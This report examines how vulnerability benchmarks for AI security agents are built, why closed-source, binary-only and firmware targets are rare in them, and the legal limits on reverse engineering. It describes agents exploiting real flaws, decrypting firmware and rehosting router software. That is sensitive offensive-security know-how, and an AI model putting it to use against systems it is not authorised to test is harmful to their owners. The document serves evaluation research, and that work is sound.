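# Closed-source, binary-only and firmware targets in containerized vulnerability benchmarks

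## How a vulnerability becomes a benchmark task, and three ways a target can lack source code

A vulnerability benchmark is a collection of programs with security flaws that researchers use to test how well AI agents do security work. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that connects the model to tools such as a command line or a debugger. For each task, the agent receives a vulnerable program, called the target, and has to find, trigger, exploit or repair the flaw. An automatic check, called the oracle, then decides whether the agent succeeded. AI developers cite the results when they describe a new model. Anthropic used to report scores on one benchmark, CyberGym, in its system cards, the documents that accompany its models. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) reports that Anthropic has dropped CyberGym as saturated,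 meaning so easy that it no longer distinguishes strong models from one another.

Most of these suites contain open-source programs that run on Linux. Attackers also target routers, Windows components, phone apps and business software whose makers publish no source code. Such products seldom appear in the benchmarks, largely because of how benchmark authors build tasks.

### From a CVE record to a container

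A benchmark task often starts from a public record of a vulnerability. The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly reported flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2023-44418. Databases such as the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) add a short description, the affected vendor, product and versions, a weakness category, a severity score and links. Security people call a flaw an n-day once it is public or patched, and a zero-day while its vendor does not yet know of it. Tasks that target a specific flaw use n-days, because the task's author needs to know the answer to mark responses.

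The NVD exists to show administrators what they need to update. In *ARVO*, a dataset of reproducible bugs, Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026) point out that its entries typically lack three things a test needs: an environment to run the software in, a verified fix and an input that triggers the flaw. Such an input is called a proof of concept (PoC), and it triggers the vulnerability without necessarily giving anyone control of the program. Supplying the missing pieces by hand is slow. Mei and colleagues cite an earlier project that spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 vulnerabilities.

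Once the pieces exist, authors usually put them in a container. A container packages a program with its libraries and settings and runs it isolated from the rest of the machine, while sharing the kernel (the core of the operating system) with the host computer. Docker is the usual tool. Isolation is useful when the agent's job is to break software, and a container also gives every model the same files in the same state. Containers start in seconds and need no operating system of their own, so one server can run many side by side. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started each of its 450 agent runs in a fresh Ubuntu container and discarded it afterwards, so that nothing from one run could leak into the next.

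A container shares its host's kernel, so a container on a Linux host can use only a Linux kernel. Without an emulator, it can run only programs compiled for the host's type of processor.

### One image-library bug, step by step

libheif is an open-source library that reads and writes HEIF pictures. One of its functions converts an image between colour formats and copies the transparency values across row by row. The faulty code always copied two bytes per pixel. That is right for high-dynamic-range pictures and twice too much for ordinary ones, where the copy ran past the end of the memory set aside for it. Programmers call this a heap buffer overflow, the heap being the memory that a program requests while it runs. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds open-source projects huge numbers of altered inputs until something crashes, found the bug and kept the crashing input. So this bug came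 with a PoC, although Mei and colleagues identify it by an OSS-Fuzz issue number and give no CVE.

The author of a task first needs the fixing commit, the recorded code change that repaired the vulnerability. OSS-Fuzz usually checks once a day whether the newest version still crashes, which yields a range of commits. Mei and colleagues narrow the range by bisection. They build the program at a commit in the middle, run the PoC, discard the half that cannot contain the fix, and repeat. For libheif, the range was wrong because OSS-Fuzz had attributed the fix to a commit that only edited the README file. The real fix, a small change with the message "fix wrong memcpy size", came nearly two years later, and until then the tracker listed an open vulnerability as resolved. From hand-checked samples, the team estimates that 89.4% of the fixes located by bisection are correct. Most of the wrong ones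 stopped the crash without fixing the bug, for example by altering the test harness. The whole process requires public source code with its full history and a developer who has already fixed the flaw.

Next the author checks out the version just before the fix, along with every dependency at the version it had on that date. An average bug in ARVO involves about four dependencies, and the image tool ImageMagick relies on 15. Old download addresses stop working when projects move, so someone has to find replacements.

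The author then compiles both the vulnerable and the repaired version with a sanitizer, a set of checks that the compiler inserts around memory accesses. When the program reads or writes memory it should not, the checks stop it and print a report of which functions were running. Without them, an overflow like the one in libheif may overwrite neighbouring data and still let the program finish normally. The usual kind of sanitizer is added at compile time, so the author needs the source and a working build recipe. OSS-Fuzz projects supply recipes, but these tend to stop working over time. On a random sample of 100 bugs, OSS-Fuzz's own reproduction tool rebuilt and triggered 37, and the ARVO tool 81.

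The PoC now runs on both builds, and it must crash the vulnerable one but not the repaired one. This differential test rules out inputs that crash both versions, since they have probably hit some other bug. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to decide whether an agent's own PoC reproduces the intended flaw. Suites differ in strictness. Mei and colleagues do not require the type and address of the crash to match the original report, whereas *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) requires the expected type of error at the expected location.

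The last step is packaging. ARVO publishes one Docker image of the vulnerable version and one of the fixed version, so anyone can replay the libheif crash with a single command. libheif also meets two more conditions without any extra work. It runs as an ordinary Linux user-space program, on top of the kernel and without special hardware, and its licence, the LGPL, lets third parties distribute copies. Lee and colleagues list the licence of every project in their suite, and most are permissive ones such as MIT, BSD or Apache. To turn the package into a CyberGym-style task, the task's creator gives the agent the vulnerable source and a short description of the flaw, and withholds the reference PoC and the fix.

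Even under these favourable conditions, most candidates never become tasks. Lee and colleagues began with 38,201 records of flaws in open-source projects and found adequate bug reports for 4,836. They could set up an environment with a sanitizer report for 898, and ended with 200 verified tasks, about 0.5% of the original records. Some of that loss reflects their choice of C and C++ projects. But among the 898, the hardest step was getting a working PoC, which succeeded in 39.4% of attempts.

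### The same steps with a router

CVE-2023-44418 is also a heap overflow. It is in `prog.cgi`, a program that handles requests to the web interface of the D-Link DIR-X3260 home router. It is one of the 30 cases that He and colleagues selected for their benchmark of vulnerabilities in firmware, the software image that runs a device.

The code of `prog.cgi` has no public repository, so there is no fixing commit to find. Vendors ship a fix as a whole new image, which mixes the relevant change with all the others. An analyst can compare the old and new compiled programs (patch diffing), but that requires reverse engineering, whereas an automated search was enough for libheif.

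Checking out the earlier version means finding the right old firmware image on the web. Even if the file is still there, it may be hard to unpack. The DIR-X3260 image is in an encrypted format that the standard unpacking tool cannot read, and the runs that decrypted it used a key from a related model. Some agents in the study instead downloaded the manufacturer's GPL package, which contains the source of the router's open-source components that the GPL licence requires the manufacturer to publish. Such packages look like firmware source, but He and colleagues note that they lack the shared libraries the programs need to run, and the vendor's own code is normally absent.

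Without the source code, people outside the company can't do the build step, so they can't recompile the target with a sanitizer. The only evidence left is a plain crash, which an overflow may not produce.

Running the PoC is harder still. Router firmware generally contains code for MIPS or ARM processors, while most servers use x86 chips. Its programs also read their settings at start-up from NVRAM, a small store on the device, and use hardware that a server does not have. Rehosting, which means running the firmware in an emulator, works for some images and fails for others. *FirmCure* (2026) describes reproducing known flaws in several router images that earlier tools could not start. For this router, one model in the study, GLM-5.2, got the real `prog.cgi` running with a stand-in for the missing NVRAM and triggered the overflow. The scoring checklist of He and colleagues does not include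 a differential test, which would require rehosting the repaired image as well. For overflows, it accepts signs such as a crash signal or a memory dump from the real firmware program.

Redistribution is also a problem, because no open-source licence covers D-Link's own programs. He and colleagues avoid it by not supplying the target. The agent receives the CVE number and has to download the firmware image itself, so the containers hold the agent's workspace but none of the router's software. This makes the runs somewhat harder to repeat exactly. For two of the command-injection cases, the download links were dead or restricted to certain regions, and almost no run obtained the firmware.

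### Closed-source, binary-only and firmware

The router fails every step at once, but it has three distinct difficulties, and another target may have only one or two of them.

A target is *closed-source* if its owner does not publish the code. It is *binary-only* if the tester receives compiled code without the source, even if the source is public. The term *firmware* refers to the kind of machine the software is for. *MobileCybench* (2026) shows how much binary-only status depends on what the tester is given. It gives agents the same 13 Android apps in two forms, once with source code and once only as an installation file that a tool has obfuscated to make the code hard to read. Each app has the same owner and platform in both forms, but only the second form is binary-only.

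| Example | Closed-source | Binary-only | Firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-source library delivered as a stripped binary | no | yes | no |
| A company's unpublished program, tested by its own staff with the code in hand | yes | no | no |
| OpenWrt, an open-source operating system for routers, with its source | no | no | yes |
| Windows kernel components, tested by outsiders | yes | yes | no |
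| The D-Link DIR-X3260 image | yes, apart from its open-source parts | yes | yes |

The case in the first row is the most common in recent research. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compiles well-known open-source projects and provides only the compiled programs. *Veritas* (2026), a system that judges suspected flaws in compiled programs, uses the same kind of test cases. The case in the fourth row is rarer. Examples include the Windows kernel benchmark mentioned at the start and *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026), which describes agents working on Windows services and drivers (COTS stands for commercial off-the-shelf).

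The distinction affects how to interpret a headline score. A good result on stripped open-source libraries is evidence that an agent can read machine code, but much weaker evidence that it could get a router's web server to start. The result may also overstate the agent's ability if the model saw the library's source during training.

### What compilation removes, and what tools recover

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and discards most of what made the source readable. Wijayadi and colleagues list variable names, types, comments and source-level structure among the losses. A freshly built file often keeps function names and debugging information in separate tables, but a stripped binary lacks those too.

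The libheif repair illustrates the effect. In the source, the corrected line sets a variable named `copyWidth` to twice the width if `hdr` is true and to the width otherwise, which is almost self-explanatory. The compiled version has a test, a doubling and a memory copy, with nothing to indicate that the code deals with pictures, transparency or dynamic range.

A disassembler turns the bytes back into a list of instructions. A decompiler goes further and reconstructs C-like code with conditions, loops and function calls, but the names are placeholders and the types are guesses. Both tools make errors, so an agent has to check what it reads by running the program. The amount of code is also a burden. Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, recovers 2,794 functions in the median CyberBinGym target. However, *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) points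 out that an agent can identify a vulnerability correctly without recovering the original names, types or source, which is a reason to be wary of tests that score only such recovery.

The term "stripped binary" doesn't specify compiler settings, which also matter. *Veritas* compiled its test programs without optimisation to preserve their structure, while Wijayadi and colleagues compiled theirs as a distributor would. Optimisation can merge functions and rearrange code, so the optimised programs are probably a good deal harder to read.

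Stripping is also not enough to make a binary-only task fair, because a sanitizer leaves its own checks and error messages in the compiled file, and these can reveal where the program fails. Wijayadi and colleagues therefore give the agent clean builds and run the differential test on separate instrumented builds that the agent cannot access. They can do this because they have the source code. For a Windows driver or the DIR-X3260, only the vendor could make the instrumented build.

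## What the existing suites contain, and where exploited vulnerabilities are found

Most people who build public suites avoid this problem by choosing programs with public source code. CyberGym and SEC-bench consist entirely of such programs. Other suites cover different kinds of software or require more than a crash.

In *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), agents attack web applications over a network. In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), they start with an input that triggers a flaw and try to develop it into an exploit that runs code with privileges the attacker should not have. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) sets a similar task only for V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge. The paper also describes BountyBench, a suite of 40 web-application flaws from bug bounties, which are rewards that organisations pay for reporting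 vulnerabilities. *CVE-Genie* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses cooperating agents to reproduce published CVEs. It produces material for benchmarks rather than testing models, but it draws on a wider range of software than the suites do.

| Suite | Size | Software, language, platform | What the agent receives | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 flaws, 188 projects | C and C++ programs on Linux | Vulnerable source, a running copy, a description of the flaw | Differential test with sanitizers |
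| SEC-bench | 200 CVEs, 29 projects | C and C++ programs on Linux | Source, description and sanitizer report; also a PoC if the task is to write a patch | Sanitizer reports the expected error, or stops reporting it after the patch |
| CVE-Bench | 40 CVEs | Web applications in several languages, in Linux containers | Address of the running application and eight possible goals; in one setting, the NVD description | Grader looks for the effects of any of the eight attacks |
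| BountyBench | 40 bounties, 25 systems | Web applications | Separate tasks to detect, exploit and patch | Pass or fail for each task |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws: 520 in user-space programs, 185 in V8, 193 in the Linux kernel | C and C++ on Linux | Source, build scripts, compiled program, triggering input, description | Agent must retrieve a secret; a second agent checks that it used the intended flaw |
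| ExploitBench | 41 flaws | V8 (C++) on Linux | Source with its history, the patch, nine compiled builds | 16 automatic checks, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code |
| CVE-Genie | 428 CVEs reproduced out of 841 | 267 projects in 22 languages, on Ubuntu | CVE record and source, plus patch and advisories where they exist | A script that agents write and review for each CVE |

The suites overlap. Wang and colleagues took 1,368 of CyberGym's vulnerabilities from ARVO, and ExploitGym's user-space programs come mainly from CyberGym. Five projects supply 132 of the 200 tasks in SEC-bench, including 43 from the media tool gpac and 31 from ImageMagick. A developer who reports good scores on three of these suites may well have tested their model on many of the same programs.

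The range is also narrow outside this table. Wang, Schiller and colleagues sort twelve suites, including their own, into four categories: hacking-competition puzzles, user-space programs, browsers and kernels. There is no category for phones or device firmware.

### How closed products drop out

CVE-Bench has the most explicit selection rule. Zhu and colleagues started from the CVEs published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and kept critical flaws in free and open-source web applications. They excluded any that depended on a platform such as Windows or that they could not reproduce. They justify the criteria as a whole by citing "significance, transparency, and reproducibility".

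The agents in CVE-Bench don't need the source, though. They get a web address, much as an outside attacker would, and the grader looks for effects on the server such as a changed database table or an unauthorised administrator login. (Lee and Brumley describe this grader as based on sanitizers, which does not match the account by Zhu and colleagues.) A proprietary web application could serve as a target in the same way. The people building the benchmark do need the source, because they have to install the vulnerable version and write a working reference exploit, which took them 5 to 24 hours per CVE. Where no PoC was public, they worked from the CVE description and any available patch.

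Most of the other suites contain no closed products because the databases that supply their flaws do not include any. Lee and colleagues built SEC-bench from OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, so closed products were already excluded when the team chose C and C++ projects for their "prevalence in critical infrastructure and their susceptibility to memory safety vulnerabilities".

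CyberGym takes all its flaws from OSS-Fuzz, which serves only open-source projects. Its filters also rely on a public development history. Wang and colleagues used a language model to turn each fixing commit's message into the description the agent reads, and dropped flaws whose messages were too vague or covered several fixes.

ExploitGym draws on more sources, including the Chromium issue tracker and two collections of Linux kernel flaws, kernelCTF and syzbot, which are also records of open-source development. For some of the V8 tasks, the team recovered the triggering inputs from unit tests that V8's developers had published with their fixes. The team also had to recompile every user-space program without sanitizers, which would otherwise stop an exploit at its first memory error. Wang, Schiller and colleagues acknowledge that the suite leaves out Windows, iOS and Android, but do not present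 this as deliberate.

Containers alone do not explain the restriction to Linux. ExploitGym's kernel tasks each start a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. A suite could in principle run another operating system this way, although licences and hardware requirements would be obstacles.

Lee and Brumley define a task as a single known vulnerability "in an open-source target". They chose V8 because it is widely used and well defended. Their oracle also depends on the source code. For example, to test whether an agent's code can read memory outside the area V8 confines it to, a grader compiled into the engine places a random number there and checks whether the code returns it.

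Newer work has mostly moved to harder open-source programs. SEC-bench Pro, an extension that Lee and Brumley mention, covers two JavaScript engines, V8 and Firefox's SpiderMonkey. It keeps the sanitizer oracle and adds a language model to judge whether the agent triggered the right bug.

### From all CVEs to 841

CVE-Genie comes closest to sampling vulnerabilities in general. Ullah and colleagues considered CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025. They kept those whose records either linked to the relevant source on GitHub or named affected versions with publicly available source, without filtering by operating system, language or type of flaw. This left 841 CVEs in 440 projects. The agents reproduced 428 of these CVEs, about 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE.

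The number of CVEs that failed the selection criteria for lack of source is not reported. The NVD recorded more than 40,000 vulnerabilities in 2025, so 841 is about 2% of a typical recent year. The other 98% cannot all be assumed to be closed-source. Lee and colleagues started from 38,201 open-source records, which span many years but still suggest far more than 841 a year. Some CVEs were probably lost because it is difficult to match a CVE record to a repository automatically. The share lost for lack of source could be large, but it cannot be determined from these figures.

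Ullah and colleagues argue that their filter does not bias the selection towards particular types of vulnerability. About 55% of all CVEs in the period fall into the 25 weakness categories that MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, ranks as most dangerous, and the proportion is the same among the 841 selected. About half of all CVEs lack a PoC or exploit details, compared with 49% of the selection, which is useful evidence that the selected CVEs are not just the best documented ones. But two samples can match on both measures and still contain very different products. The 25 categories include both memory errors and web flaws, so an equal total is little evidence that the mix is the same, and neither measure covers vendor, platform or type of device.

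The 440 projects include 156 web applications and backends and 147 libraries and frameworks, but only 18 pieces of embedded or networking software.

A Windows-only flaw in an open-source program can be among the 841 selected vulnerabilities, but the agents work in an Ubuntu virtual machine, where they may be unable to run it. While testing its setup stage, the team also found cases that needed external hardware, which the later agents could not exploit. The 51% success rate therefore reflects the test environment as well as the agents' skill. CVE-Genie has an option for closed-source software, in which the user supplies the repository's address. That would suit a company reproducing flaws in its own code, but it does not support binary-only targets.

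### What the figures on exploited vulnerabilities count

Most of the evidence that this selection matters comes from *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, which introduces a reverse-engineering test called SRE-Bench. The paper reports that 46.5% of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited come from vendors that do not release source code, and that more than 48% of the zero-days exploited in 2025 targeted proprietary enterprise software.

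The first number refers to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses to tell government agencies which flaws to patch first. The catalogue lists a vendor and a product for each entry but has no field for whether the source is public. The 46.5% is therefore based on the paper's own classification and should be treated with some caution.

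As worded, the 46.5% figure is also based on the type of vendor instead of the type of product. This is a problem for companies like Microsoft and Apple, which publish a good deal of source code but keep Windows and most of iOS closed. If they count as vendors that release source, the figure misses many flaws in closed products and is too low. If they count as closed vendors, it includes flaws in the code they publish.

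The second number comes from Google's annual review of zero-days, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), which counts 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. *Google GTIG* (Paganini, 2026) reports that 43 of the 90, or 47.8%, targeted enterprise technologies, so "more than 48%" is slightly too high. The word "proprietary" is a bigger discrepancy, because Paganini's category is enterprise technology.

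"Enterprise" describes who uses a product. SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026) describes the targets as business infrastructure and security appliances, in contrast to consumer software. Many such appliances are closed, but enterprise software can be open-source, as are all six business-management applications in CVE-Bench. End-user products, the other category, include closed systems such as Windows and iOS. Closed products therefore probably account for more than 48% of the 90 zero-days, but that percentage counts enterprise products and cannot establish the share that is closed.

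Google's breakdown gives firmer evidence of a gap in the coverage of network equipment. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025), 44% of the zero-days Google counted that year targeted enterprise products, and over 60% of those were in networking or security products, which makes at least 26% of the total. Embedded and networking software accounts for 4% of the projects in CVE-Genie's selection. The comparison is rough because one figure counts vulnerabilities and the other counts projects, but the difference is large enough that network equipment is very likely underrepresented.

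### How far the mismatch biases a capability estimate

The suites leave out nearly half of the targets that matter, but the two percentages alone don't show that the suites exaggerate what agents can do.

Both lists are selected samples, because a flaw appears only after someone has noticed an attack and identified the vulnerability behind it. Owners can rarely inspect the inside of a closed appliance, so some attacks on these devices probably go unnoticed. Large software companies have teams that look for attacks on their own products, which may make those products seem to be targeted more often than they are. Tarre (2026), in *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks*, reports that Google cautions its numbers may shift as past incidents come to light, and the 2024 count has already risen from 75 to 78. The lists also give equal weight to a flaw that attackers used once and one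 they used against thousands of organisations.

Even a perfect list would show only where agents' abilities matter, not how well agents do there. Suppose a share *w* of the relevant targets is closed, and an agent succeeds on a share *s* of open targets and *c* of closed ones. Its overall success rate is (1 − *w*)*s* + *wc*. A suite of open targets measures *s*, which overstates the overall rate by *w*(*s* − *c*).

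If *w* is 46.5% and the suite reports 20%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 10.7%, if the agent fails on every closed target, to 57.2%, if it succeeds on every one. The range is as wide as *w*, and whether 20% is too high or too low depends on whether closed targets are harder or easier. This calculation favors the suites, because it assumes that their tasks resemble the open-source flaws that attackers use.

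Closed targets are probably harder for an outsider. Ullah and colleagues withheld information from agents on 15 CVEs that CVE-Genie could reproduce reliably. The agents reproduced 10 without the fixing commit and 9 with only the CVE description, and they still had the source code in both cases. Wang and colleagues found that CyberGym agents did much better with a crash trace, which lists function names, source files and line numbers. An outsider who tests a stripped binary has neither the commit nor those names. In SRE-Bench, several models that do well on source-code security fully solved less than a third of the compiled programs, although the newest model did far better.

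However, a suite built from OSS-Fuzz may understate how often an agent could exploit the kind of flaw that attackers choose. ExploitGym agents succeeded more often on V8 flaws reported by people than on those found by automated fuzzing. Wang, Schiller and colleagues suggest that people tend to report more serious bugs, while fuzzers often find crashes that are hard to exploit. Flaws on the CISA and Google lists are known to be exploitable, since somebody has exploited them. CyberGym and SEC-bench are also limited to flaws that sanitizers can detect, so they miss problems such as command injection in a router's web interface, which may require no work on memory layout.

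Source availability is also a poor guide to how well a product resists attack. V8 is open-source and one of the hardest targets in any suite. In the main ExploitBench setting, none of the eight publicly available models achieved arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while Claude Mythos Preview, which was not public at the time, did so on 18. A cheap router with few defences could be easier to exploit than V8 once its software is running, even without the source.

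Closed products also contain open-source components, such as V8 in Chrome and the GPL-licensed programs in the D-Link router. An agent's ability to find flaws in such a component partly carries over to the products that include it. The agent still has to work out which version the vendor used, whether the vendor changed it, and whether an attacker can reach the faulty code from outside.

ExploitGym shows how much the mix of targets matters even when every target is open-source and the agent always gets the code. With standard defences switched off, the two strongest agents had these results:

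| Model | User-space programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All tasks (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 (20.6%) | 38 (20.5%) | 12 (6.2%) | 157 (17.5%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 (13.7%) | 27 (14.6%) | 22 (11.4%) | 120 (13.4%) |

Mythos Preview leads overall, but GPT-5.5 would have come first in a suite made up only of kernel flaws. Adding a new type of target could therefore change the ranking of models as well as their scores. Test conditions can affect scores more than the mix of targets does. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with standard defences switched on, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45, a drop of 71%, whereas failure on every closed target in the calculation above would reduce the score by 46.5%.

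The existing suites probably overstate how likely an agent is to succeed on a comparable flaw when attacking a closed product from outside, because they supply information that the agent would have to reconstruct. The ExploitGym results suggest that this bias could easily be smaller than the effect of turning defences on. An open-source score is a more reasonable guide for a company testing its own unpublished code, because the company already has most of that information.

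## Licences and platforms: why Windows, Apple and mobile software is hard to package

The LGPL lets anyone study libheif's code, pass on copies and publish what they find. A team that wants a proprietary program in its suite has to secure separate permissions to reverse-engineer the program, give copies to other people who want to run the same test, and publish the results. It can easily have permission to reverse-engineer the program but not to share copies.

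Several kinds of law apply at once, and an act that is lawful under one can still break another. Copyright reserves copying and distribution to the program's owner. The licence agreement, a contract between owner and user, often forbids reverse engineering, which means working out how a compiled program functions. Separate rules protect technical locks, such as the encryption on the D-Link DIR-X3260 image, even if the person who opens the lock copies nothing.

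### Taking a program apart under US law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Decrypting a router's firmware probably counts as bypassing such a measure. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses, and the current list of exemptions, published in the Federal Register (2024), includes good-faith security research.

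The exemption covers work on a lawfully acquired device that runs the program, or on a computer or network whose owner or operator has agreed. The work must be done only to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in an environment designed to avoid harm to the public. The researcher must use the resulting information primarily to make that class of devices or its users safer, and must not handle it in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

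This wording fits someone with a router on the desk well, but it fits a benchmark less well. The agents that He and colleagues tested on router flaws downloaded a firmware image and worked on it on a server, without a physical router. If the server's owner agrees and the firmware runs there in an emulator, the server is arguably a computer on which the program operates. The wording is harder to apply to an image that an agent has decrypted but cannot start.

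The purpose is also open to argument, because the main product of a benchmark run is a score for an AI model. The flaw is usually an n-day that the vendor has already repaired, so the run does not make that particular router safer. On the other hand, the run tests a security flaw from start to finish, and the people who defend routers benefit from knowing how well agents attack them. The second reading seems more natural, but an objector could point to the word "solely" in the rule. The condition about avoiding harm is easier to meet, since the agent works in an isolated container.

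The exemption gives limited protection even to a project that meets every condition. It is no defence under other laws, and the rule explicitly mentions the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute on unauthorised access to computers. Nor does it override licence terms or give anyone the right to distribute copies. Section 1201 also separately bans supplying circumvention tools, and the three-yearly exemptions do not lift that ban. Distributing a suite with a decryption script for a vendor's firmware is therefore riskier than decrypting an image privately for research.

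The exemption took effect on 28 October 2024 and lasts three years, but a benchmark should ideally remain usable for longer. Renewal has been fairly routine when someone petitions for it. In the 2024 round, the Register of Copyrights recommended renewing every exemption that had a renewal petition, and only one existing exemption, on video-game controls for people with physical disabilities, had none. The U.S. Copyright Office set a deadline of 24 August 2026 for renewal petitions in the next round, and renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

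### Testing and decompiling in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009), usually called the Software Directive, gives the owner the exclusive right to copy, distribute, translate or alter a program, and even to load and run it if that involves making a copy. It applies to programs in any form, including those built into hardware, so it covers firmware. Three of its exceptions matter for vulnerability research.

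| Provision | What a lawful user may do | Main limit | Can a contract remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1) | Copy or alter the program where its intended use requires this, including to correct errors | Only what that use makes necessary | A contract can regulate error correction but not rule it out entirely |
| Article 5(3) | Observe, study or test how the program works, to find the ideas behind it | Only while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing it as the user is entitled to do | No |
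| Article 6 | Decompile the parts needed to make an independent program work with it | The user may not use the information for other goals, or share it unless the independent program requires this | No |

Article 5(3) looks like the best fit for a benchmark. An agent that starts a program, sends it malformed input and watches for a crash is observing and testing how the program functions, which a licence cannot forbid. But in most binary-only tasks the agent also decompiles the program, which is legally a different act.

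The EU Court of Justice's *Top System v Belgium* (2021) is the leading judgment on decompiling software to fix errors without the owner's permission. Top System, a Belgian software company, had built applications for SELOR, the office that selects staff for Belgium's public services. Some of them had operating problems in 2008, and the two sides could not agree on a solution. SELOR decompiled part of the company's framework software and disabled a defective function. Top System sued, arguing that the law allowed decompilation without the owner's permission only to make programs work together (interoperability).

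The judges held that decompilation reproduces a program's code and translates its form, so it falls within the owner's exclusive rights. But they also held that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, without having to meet the conditions of Article 6. (The case concerned the directive's 1991 predecessor, whose relevant wording is the same.)

This is much less useful for a benchmark than for a customer who wants to repair a product. The Court of Justice of the EU described an error as a defect that makes a program malfunction and affects its intended use. A router with a heap overflow can carry traffic for years without malfunctioning, so it is debatable whether a dormant security flaw qualifies. Decompilation also has to be necessary, which is harder to argue when the vendor already offers a fix, as is usually the case for the old versions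 that benchmarks target. Tasks where an agent writes a patch are closer to error correction than tasks where it triggers a crash, but nobody intends to install the patch.

The contract can narrow the exception further, for example by assigning all corrective maintenance to the owner. A purchaser who decompiles a program to correct errors may not use the result for anything else. European teams therefore have a stronger legal basis for testing a running program than for reading its decompiled code. A licence clause against reverse engineering is void where it conflicts with Article 5(3) or Article 6, but it may well be enforceable against someone who decompiles a program to look for vulnerabilities.

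### The virtual iPhone

For phones, the most relevant US case is Apple's 2019 suit against Corellium, a company founded in 2017 that sells virtual devices to security researchers. Apple sued after talks to buy the company for about $23 million failed. The Eleventh Circuit's 2023 appeal ruling, *Apple Inc. v. Corellium, Inc.*, describes in some detail what it takes to run iOS on non-Apple hardware.

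Apple packages each iOS release in a file that anyone can download from its servers for free. Corellium's software, CORSEC, unpacks the file and changes it so that it runs on other hardware. Among other things, it switches off the check that the firmware is genuine, alters the list of software the phone trusts, and generates a cryptographic ticket that authorises the installation. It also adds functions that an ordinary iPhone lacks, so a researcher can halt running processes, follow the calls that apps make to the operating system, and modify the kernel. The researcher can also freeze the virtual phone in a particular state and clone it, so that several tests start from the same point, as a benchmark requires.

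The Eleventh Circuit decided that Corellium's use of iOS was fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent. The judges weighed the doctrine's four factors. They considered the product transformative because it enables security research, and they regarded iOS as functional software outside the core of what copyright protects. They also found that Corellium took no more than it needed and that its product did not substantially harm the market for iOS. The court reached this result even though Corellium charges for the product.

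The ruling helps anyone who wants to analyse a closed operating system in a modified, virtual form, but they should not rely on it too heavily. The court marked it "do not publish", so it is not binding precedent. The court also settled only the claim about iOS itself and sent two others back to the lower court. One concerned Apple's icons and wallpapers. The other was for contributory infringement, or helping others to infringe, which is an obvious worry for people who distribute a benchmark.

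The third reason is that Apple had also accused Corellium of breaking the DMCA's rules against bypassing technical locks. Finnegan (2021), a law firm, noted that the lower court's fair-use decision did not resolve this claim, and asked whether Corellium's victory might be hollow. SecurityWeek cites reports of a settlement in August 2021, days before Apple appealed. By then only the copyright claims were left, so the appeal court did not decide whether a virtual iPhone unlawfully circumvents Apple's protections.

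Corellium also screens customers before it lets them use its product, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the lower court's decision. Public benchmarks do not restrict access this way, and anyone can download an ARVO image.

### Copies for other testers

Permission to analyse a program does not include permission to distribute it. The Software Directive reserves "any form of distribution to the public" to the copyright owner. Someone who buys a copy in the EU can generally resell it, but a benchmark author needs to keep a copy and let hundreds of people make more. The restriction also applies to free downloads such as the iOS file, because Apple still owns the copyright.

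A European team could not publish the output of a decompiler such as Ghidra in place of a proprietary binary either, because the Court of Justice of the EU applied the ban on public distribution to decompiled code.

The common solution is to tell other testers where to find the software. With CORSEC, the customer downloads the iOS file manually, or the program fetches it from Apple's servers. In an early version, Corellium also supplied the file on USB sticks. Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft benchmark in which agents operate a Windows desktop, has users fetch the system image themselves. Each user deals with Microsoft directly, and the benchmark is distributed with only its own files. The router tasks of He and colleagues work in much the same way.

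The weakness is that a vendor may replace a file without changing its name or address, so a second team may test a version in which the flaw no longer exists. Li, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of emulation tools for microcontroller firmware, deal with this by publishing a hash of each file, a short value computed from its contents. They started with 25,654 files from two existing collections and ended with 4,571 distinct images for ARM Cortex-M chips, which are common in connected devices. They do not pass on the images, because some may be subject to copyright or redistribution restrictions, but they publish each one's MD5 hash, its identifier in the original collection and the mappings between them. Anyone who obtains a file from an authorised source can compute its hash and check that it is the same file.

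A hash is only useful to someone who can get the file. FirmLine, the larger of the two collections, is public. OTACap contributed 4,147 of the original files, about 16%, but its creators gave Li and colleagues access under a non-disclosure agreement. Another team would have to ask the creators for its own copy, and could repeat only part of the study if they refused.

The survey team reduces this problem by releasing its intermediate results. For each image, these include the memory address at which the tools tried to load it, the outcome of each attempt to start it, and the category of problem when an attempt failed. Other researchers can use them to look for mistakes in the analysis without having the firmware. Releasing such results helps less for a benchmark, because people want to run new models on the tasks and need the target to do so.

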